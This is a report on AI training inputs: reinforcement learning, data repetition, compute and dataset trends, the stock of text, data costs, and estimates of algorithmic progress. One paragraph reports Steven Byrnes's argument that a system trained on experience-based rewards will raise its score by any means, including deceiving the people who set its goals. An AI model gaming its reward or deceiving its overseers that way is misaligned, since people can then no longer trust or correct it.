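Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts, so training seemed mainly to make existing abilities more reliable. Liu, Diao and colleagues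 (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Both results can be right, since the first study tested shorter training on a narrower range of problems.

Repetition also works differently at this stage. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of training models to imitate long worked solutions: many passes over a small set of examples, or one pass over a larger set, with the same number of training steps. Repeating the small set can give better results even when more examples are available. In one comparison based on only 200 examples, the model also lost less of its general knowledge with repetition. A likely reason is that the model already has most of the relevant knowledge and is learning a way of working, which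 takes fewer distinct examples than learning facts.

### Tasks and reliable scoring as the scarce input

When a model generates its own attempts at problems, developers run out of suitable problems rather than examples. If the model fails or solves a problem on every attempt, all the attempts receive the same score, so training can't favor one over another. Useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time, and they become too easy as it improves. Khatri and colleagues removed problems from training once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

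Scoring has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, then 100,000 attempts produce 100 correct answers and 999 incorrect ones that the checker accepts. About 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers, and more compute only trains the model further on the checker's mistakes.

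Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that the shortage of data is really a shortage of independent confirmation, because a model can generate unlimited text but something outside it has to establish whether the text is true. They add that most online services are poor places to train because search results change from one query to the next, prices go out of date and pages respond at different speeds. If each step of a task works 90% of the time, a six-step task succeeds 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time, even if the model makes no mistakes.

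Ding and Wang recommend commercial supply networks as training environments, because a payment or a delivery confirms the result. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They offer it as a hypothesis and list experiments that could refute it. The more general argument about confirmation does not depend on this hypothesis.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models have used up most of the high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that future systems will learn mainly from acting in the world. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more, and a program checked each one.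 Outside mathematics, they propose basing rewards on measurements such as exam results, health data or profits.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a system trained to raise a measurement will learn to raise it by any means that work, including deceiving the people who set the goal. He added that nobody knows how to write a reward that prevents this. His concern is safety, but the point also applies to data, since a system trained on experience with a misleading score learns the wrong behavior.

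Some data also takes time to collect, and faster chips will not shorten that time. This is true of a robot's experience, a trial of a new drug or a year of school. Simulations can help where people understand the process well enough to simulate it, but that understanding is weakest in the subjects where new data would be most valuable.

### How large the tests were

The experiments measured the following savings:

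| Substitute for new data | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over text | Loss 0.5% higher than with new text | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion distinct tokens |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | Equivalent to 3.75 times the text | Five models of 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million distinct tokens |
| Copies of the text with gaps | Equivalent to about 1.3 times the text | Up to 1.4 billion parameters, 400 million distinct tokens |
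| Self-play | No human examples needed | Go, at about 10²³ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | From 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition | A model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |

The test with four passes used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the ensemble experiment used 200 million tokens, one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. Such savings may hold for much larger models, as Kim and colleagues predict. But the useful number of passes depends on the model's size, the amount of distinct text and the strength of weight decay, so a forecaster cannot apply one multiplier to every future system. Compute has produced useful training data at large scale for games and checkable problems, but no experiment described here has done the same for work that only people can judge.

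## Records of real training runs and of the text that exists

To forecast how much compute and data developers will need, researchers have collected figures on deployed systems and estimated how much usable text people have written.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

Epoch AI reports in *AI scaling* that its public database covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present. Where a developer has not published a model's training compute, Epoch AI tries to estimate it, usually by one of the two methods described at the start.

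If the developer has published a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, the formula 6ND is enough to estimate the training compute. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, as its name indicates. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of language models. Using all 235 billion parameters in the formula would give a result more than ten times too high.

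Sometimes outsiders know only about the hardware. Suppose a developer trained a model on 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days but did not say what share of their peak rate the chips achieved. At 30%, they would have performed 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50%, 7.7 × 10²⁵. This uncertainty hardly affects a long-term trend, because if training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 1.7 equals about four months of growth.

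The choice of models is a more serious problem. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as improving on the state of the art. The records may therefore leave out projects that used a great deal of compute and had disappointing results. They show how much compute successful developers used, but not how often extra compute failed to help.

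### Before and after 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitted a separate trend to each of three groups:

| Group | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Ordinary systems, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
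| Largest systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over a decade, 20-month doublings give a 64-fold increase, while six-month doublings give a roughly million-fold one. Someone who had extended the old trend from 2010 would have underestimated the training compute of 2020 by a factor of about 16,000.

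Until about 2010, training compute grew at close to the rate of Moore's law, so a forecaster who followed computer speed was also following training compute. After that, training compute grew faster than computer speed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since then to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. The early forecasters extrapolated the price of computation and did not foresee how much more developers would pay for it.

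The third group begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo, from the time when large companies started to train systems with about 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. This may explain why OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2017. OpenAI fitted a single line to 15 systems, so the jump from ordinary systems to very large ones looked like faster growth. The researcher Alex Lyzhov found almost no growth after 2017, because GPT-3 needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

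Both results depended on a few systems at the ends of the period. Sevilla and colleagues' separation of large systems into their own group is also open to doubt. They chose the group's members by intuition, later found a statistical rule that matched their choice, and said they were not confident in the distinction. They left trends in training data for later work.

### Compute and chips since 2020

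Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier, an increase of 4.2-fold a year. Developers have since released stronger models without publishing their compute, so the true record is probably higher.

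The growth in training compute is consistent with the trends in spending and chips. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Together, these trends would increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new capacity will have to double every year, which cannot continue for long. That share has some room to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But these companies also need chips to run finished models, and Epoch AI finds that demand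 for this seems to be growing much faster than supply.

### Datasets, and what developers keep secret

Records of training data are much poorer. Epoch AI's table of language models and their datasets ends in August 2025 and has no entries for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-5. Its recent entries are largely models from Meta and Chinese companies, which publish more about their training. A trend fitted to these models describes the whole field only if the more secretive companies use similar amounts of data.

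The published figures are not always comparable either. The table lists Chinchilla's dataset as 1.4 trillion, a count of tokens. It lists 9 trillion for DBRX, a model from the American company Databricks, but this is probably a count of words, since the developer reportedly used 12 trillion tokens. Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are listed at 150 trillion and 23 trillion, so at least one of these figures may be a poor estimate. Apart from the 150 trillion, the largest entry is Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.

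Estimates of how fast datasets grow have risen repeatedly. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an early collection of more than 200 models, estimated that language datasets grew about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, found that they doubled every 15.8 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Their 2024 revision gives 2.4-fold, and Epoch AI's newer table gives 3.7-fold. The increase from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 to Qwen3's 36 trillion in 2025 is about 2.6-fold a year.

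If training compute grows fivefold a year and the DeepMind rule holds, data should grow by √5, or about 2.2-fold. Most of the recent estimates are higher. One likely reason is that developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. With compute growing fivefold and data 3.7-fold, the number of parameters used to process each token would grow only 1.35-fold a year. This comparison is rough because the fivefold figure covers only leading models, while the 3.7-fold figure covers language models in general.

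When a dataset's size is unknown, researchers sometimes estimate it from the rule that training data grows with the square root of compute. In their revision, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had each used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and inferred that each had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. This is a reasonable way to guess a dataset's size, but the guesses are not evidence for the rule, because they assume it.

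### How much text exists

The 2022 paper was the first detailed attempt to forecast when developers would run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total in five ways, which gave very different results:

| What they counted | Estimated stock |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 96 trillion words |
| Websites indexed by search engines | 220 trillion words |
| Posts on popular platforms | 440 trillion words |
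| Everything internet users write | 2,000 trillion words |
| Human speech, if people recorded it | 146,000 trillion words |

The projection of this text's growth multiplies the world's population by the share of people online and by the average amount each person writes, which is assumed to stay constant. The stock grew by about 7% a year. That rate is far below the growth in chips, and it falls as fewer people remain to come online.

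Combining all five estimates gave a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues trusted the highest figures least. They thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain 100 trillion words, but that reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort that included recording private messages, phone calls and video meetings.

Developers do not train on everything, so Villalobos and colleagues separately estimated the amount of high-quality text. They looked at what three well-known training collections contained, then estimated the total amount of digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. They assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of a high-quality collection, and scaling up gave about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They predicted that developers would use up this text before 2026, and lower-quality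 text between 2030 and 2050.

This method counts text as high-quality if developers were already using that kind in 2022. It does not measure how much a model learns from a book compared with an ordinary web page. If developers found a better way to select web pages, the stock of high-quality text would grow even with no new writing.

### Why the forecast moved

According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform collections of books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. The finding that developers can train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

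These changes raise the starting figure of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The revised estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate includes repeated passes over the same text, so the amount of distinct text is several times smaller.

Villalobos and colleagues then made two projections of how much data developers would use. One extended the past growth of datasets. The other started from a forecast of training compute and applied the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With N = D/20, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and therefore

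D = √(20 × C/6).

They gave the two projections equal weight and estimated the year in which training datasets would become as large as the stock of available text. The median estimate was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. By 2028, a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 400 trillion tokens.

The first forecast was nearly right about the demand for training text but underestimated the supply. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. That is 12 trillion words by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 0.8 words per token, which is more than the forecast's central estimate of all high-quality text. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens come to 29 trillion words, well above the upper estimate. Datasets passed the estimated limit about when Villalobos and colleagues had expected, and they kept growing because developers had found more usable text.

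No later estimate seems to have replaced the 2024 one. Xu and colleagues still cited it in 2026 as evidence that compute was outgrowing the supply of text. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the *AI Index Report 2026* also gives the range of 2026 to 2032.

TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quoted Musk in January 2025 as saying that AI training had used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during the previous year. He gave no figures, and xAI does not publish the size of its datasets. Three months later, however, Alibaba reported a dataset more than twice as large as Llama 3's. Musk may have meant that little good text remained unused, a claim outsiders cannot check.

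### Working the projection

If the stock is fixed and data use grows at a steady rate, the time left is

years left = ln(stock / present use) / ln(annual growth).

Take Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 as the present use, 300 trillion as the stock and 2.24 as the annual growth. The result is ln(8.3)/ln(2.24) = 2.6 years, which gives the end of 2027. Other assumptions give quite different dates:

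| Annual growth in data | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold, the rate in Epoch AI's table | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
| 2.24-fold, if compute grows fivefold | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 1.58-fold, if compute grows only as fast as chip sales | Mid-2027 | End of 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The earliest of these dates has passed with no clear sign that developers have run out of text. Assuming that the stock of text grows by 7% a year moves the central date by only three months.

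The stock appears inside a logarithm, as the brain's speed did in Bostrom's formula, so finding even a large amount of new text would delay the shortage only slightly. If training datasets grow 2.24-fold a year, doubling the stock adds about ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use this text, because it is private, often of low quality and divided among rival companies. They also judged that existing images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

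Training small models on extra text has the opposite effect. A developer who uses five times as many tokens per parameter needs √5 times as much text for the same compute. That increase equals one year's growth, so it brings the date forward by a year. Epoch AI projected that developers would use all the text by 2025 if they trained with 100 times as many tokens per parameter. No disclosed model came close to using all the text, apart from gpt-oss-120b, whose figure of 150 trillion tokens is doubtful. Qwen3 used about an eighth of the estimated stock.

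Limits on compute could also postpone the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of the H100's peak rate, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days but would need more than two and a half years for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta's planned Hyperion centre, expected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would need about 13 months for the same run. A developer could shorten the run by linking several sites or using less precise arithmetic, but 2028 looks early for a run of that size.

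Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging the model. Epoch AI calculates from the DeepMind formula that this could improve performance as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. The gains would then level off. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in a little under three years.

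A reply in the forum thread *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* describes a "soft consensus" at Epoch AI that data would be a smaller obstacle than compute, because generated text and more efficient methods would make up for any shortage. The reply adds that this view was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

### What compute and data cost

Developers have spent far more on compute than on data, largely because they took most of their text from the web without paying for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a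 thousand words cost $2.14 and a 70,000-word novel about $150.

They compared the result with the cost of each training run, including chips, electricity and, for some models, staff. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, even at these wages. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with an unusually cheap training run. The text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than all of it at three.

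These figures estimate the cost of replacing the text, not what anyone would pay for it. Much of the text in a web collection has little value to developers, who would never pay anyone to write it. But good writing costs far more than typing. Kandpal and Raffel's method puts the cost of the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, while the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Because the method ignores quality, it can greatly overvalue some text and undervalue other text.

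What developers actually pay for data is harder to find. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing agreements with publishers such as *The Atlantic* and Wiley and with platforms such as Reddit, but most writers whose text developers use receive nothing. Companies also rarely publish what they spend on reinforcement learning environments.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. That is about 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel. But the payment settled claims about illegal copying, so it is not a market price for the right to train on a book.

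Even this $1.5 billion settlement is small compared with spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so the settlement equals about two weeks of spending.

Compute spending has grown to a level comparable with Kandpal and Raffel's low valuation of text. At $2.14 per thousand words, Qwen3's dataset would cost about $62 billion, equal to a year and a half of Anthropic's compute spending. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's spending covers experiments and running finished models as well as training. At the *Britannica*'s cost of 80 cents a word, the dataset would cost $23 trillion.

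Villalobos and colleagues conclude that, in a data shortage, paying people to write new text may be worthwhile for small amounts of specialised material but not for general training. They calculate that ten million people writing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that if data became the main constraint, leading companies would eventually spend more on data than on compute.

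## Estimates of how much past progress came from each input

Since 2012, developers have used more compute, more data and better methods at the same time. To estimate how much each contributed, researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the compute. Each operation is then worth two under the old method, an efficiency gain of two. Researchers define

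effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain.

If a developer adopts this method and also uses four times as much compute, effective compute rises eightfold (4 × 2). Someone still using the old method would need eight times the original compute to match the result. Eightfold growth is three doublings, two from compute and one from the method.

The efficiency gain includes every improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, such as a better network design, a better update rule or better-chosen training text. Most studies call all of this algorithmic progress.

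### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI trained newer image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, at its original rate, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

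EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per epoch. Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in epochs data efficiency, but both networks trained on the same images. EfficientNet-b0 needed fewer passes over them, which doesn't show that it could have learned from fewer images.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the calculated gain would have been 30-fold. Gains also differ by task. In translation, the compute needed to reach a given quality fell 61-fold in three years.

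Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute grew for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. Better methods accounted for only about a fifth of the doublings in that growth. But they thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because it measures only the compute saved in matching AlexNet's performance and leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible.

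### Dividing credit in computer vision

The estimate also depends on the performance level the researcher chooses. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every three weeks. Older methods need enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard target, if they can reach it at all, so newer methods look much better by comparison.

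"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fits a formula to a dataset built on a collection of 124 image classifiers, which avoids the need to choose a single accuracy target. The formula predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, which stands in for the quality of methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 25 months.

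They then divided the credit with Shapley values, a technique from game theory. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and that better methods alone would have raised it to 65% and more compute alone to 70%. If methods improve first, they get 5 points of credit and compute gets 15. If compute increases first, each gets 10. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving methods 7.5 points and compute 12.5.

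By this calculation, methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, a later network trained on the same amount of data, and compute accounts for 35%. From AlexNet to the much larger ViT-e, methods account for 42%, compute for 44% and data for 15%. Across all the comparisons, the share from methods ranges from 25% to 71%.

The estimates for data are the least reliable. The sample was so small that Erdil and Besiroglu had to restrict the formula's constants in advance to keep the effect of data within realistic limits. They estimated that better methods made each image worth 38% more every year, but the 95% range ran from a 47% loss to a 134% gain.

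### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to about 230 language models. They took the DeepMind formula for loss and replaced model size and data with effective values:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years), effective data = D × e^(b × years).

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more productive. After testing about 90 versions of the formula, the team compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

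Over the whole period, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about ten-million-fold. In powers of ten, compute contributed 7 and methods 4.3, so methods accounted for about 38% of the total. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more than methods.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, later described its weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the formula can misattribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times lower.

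The study also tried to separate methods that save data from methods that save parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the view that most progress made data more productive, which would make a data shortage less likely to hold back AI. Ho considers this evidence weak because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

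### Recent estimates

Ho's 2026 review lists newer estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Scher, and by a team that included Ho. They show how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year:

| Estimate | Annual fall | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold, after an update |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2- to 40-fold |
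| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

These estimates cover different parts of training. The first covers only the initial training on general text, while the later ones include some gains from reinforcement learning and other training that follows. Ho's guess covers all training.

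One common method is to plot how training compute falls over time among models with similar abilities. Each trend line often rests on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the efficiency gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. A difference between two companies' models is weak evidence of a year's progress. The estimates are also hard to improve because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, developers have published little about their training compute since 2024.

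The disagreement affects which input appears to matter most. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and methods account for about 41% of its doublings. If methods improve tenfold instead, effective compute grows 50-fold, and methods account for 59%.

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI considers this implausible if it all came from new algorithms, since the two models' designs are not that different. Ho offers two explanations: some methods give larger gains when developers use more compute, and much of the progress comes from better data.

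### Gains that grow with compute

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual improvements, such as a different update rule or a different way of representing word order. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency over an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

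The older LSTM design reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Most language models since GPT-2 have used the transformer, which relates each token directly to earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer used 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

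This happens when two methods have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the reducible part of the loss falls with compute C as 1/C^0.06 under the old method and 1/C^0.08 under the new one, the factor by which switching reduces the compute needed grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.08), or C^0.25. Using 10,000 times as much compute therefore makes the efficiency gain ten times as large, even if no new methods are invented.

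Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical leading models in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. They estimated that all other changes together gave a gain of only 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold estimated from historical models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

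The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating the measured difference in exponents over another five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap. Still, an experiment in vision supports the idea that a method's value can depend on scale. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, retrained LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network with modern techniques and cut its error by about 60% without more data. But a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when he tried it with the same small amount of compute.

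If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared one series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with two older designs. The efficiency gain over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stayed at twofold, which means no annual progress.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

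In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should separate data from algorithms instead of combining them in one remainder. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which by his account has a nearly identical design and training methods but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and closer to the tasks that tests measure.

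Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of generated mathematics, code and test-like questions. Millidge also pointed to the money that AI companies pay experts to write problems and worked solutions. He compared this with the era of expert systems, except that experts now supply examples instead of rules.

Millidge said he had no detailed evidence, and his main comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Training on more text also takes more compute, so some of Qwen3's advantage comes from the extra compute. He proposed a cleaner test that would train old and new designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute each time.

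Gundlach and colleagues describe a 2024 study, DataComp-LM, in which Li and colleagues compared new and older web datasets by training models on them with 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in the compute needed for a given performance. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold efficiency gain from choosing better text for their own new dataset, but Gundlach and colleagues considered such estimates too uncertain to include in their total.

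In September 2026 Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reported an experiment close to the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design with its training recipe, and one public dataset. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, while the newest design and recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

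The 12-fold gain came more from better text than from more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion, so even the largest runs would hardly have exhausted it. The later collections helped because their makers had filtered the web better, for example with software trained to predict which pages improve a model.

Patel and Han doubt that the gain would be as large for leading models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from careful selection than a large one, which can learn from more varied text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times. Their runs were too small to show the main benefit of many design changes, which is to keep very large runs from failing. DataComp-LM's tenfold figure suggests that filtering still helps with up to a thousand times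 as much compute, but those runs are also far smaller than today's largest.

Estimates of progress in data also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 dataset on these mostly multiple-choice questions, but a programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured how well models predict two old collections of text, and a dataset chosen to improve mathematics or programming may hardly affect those predictions. Their estimate could therefore miss much of the progress in data that is included in later studies based on tests of ability.

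Better data probably isn't the whole explanation either. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on generated text or on the output of larger models, and still found very fast progress. But AI improved during the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose benefits grow with scale do.

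### When the inputs depend on each other

Patel and Han found that the effects of data and model design are mostly additive, because a simple sum of the two explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But changing both from the 2019 to the 2025 version improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is less than the 44-fold gain that comes from multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7).

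The shares therefore depend on which change comes first, as in the Shapley example. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination. Changing the data first gives a 12-fold gain and the new design then adds only 1.25-fold, so data gets 92% of the credit, counted in doublings. Changing the design first gives a 3.7-fold gain and data then adds about 4-fold, so data gets 52%. The average is 72%, but averaging is a convention for sharing the overlap and doesn't measure what data did alone.

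Some improvements do not fit into a single category. Studies count the change from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' as algorithmic progress, but developers need much more training text to follow the new rule. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, is also hard to classify. The small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

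The line between compute and efficiency depends on how researchers count operations. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) proposes counting the operations that a standard model would need, with every parameter active and every number stored at the same precision. Savings from using fewer parameters or less precise numbers then count as efficiency gains. If researchers instead count only the operations the chips perform, some of those savings appear as lower compute.

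These studies can estimate how much more compute an old method would have needed to match a new one, and controlled experiments can compare datasets at the scales they test. They do not show how fast AI would improve if one input stopped growing. If methods improve threefold a year whatever the scale, effective compute would keep growing threefold a year after physical compute levelled off. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that growth would stop too, because it came from using the same few methods in larger runs. Developers could still improve their data, but most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, and selection alone can improve the data only up to a limit.

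## Forecasting models and surveys of researchers

Computing power and training data grew together, so past progress cannot show what would happen if developers had plenty of one and little of the other. Forecasters have to assume an answer when they build a model. The best-known models since 2020 have mostly assumed that data will be available to anyone who can pay for the computing power to process it.

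### Biological anchors

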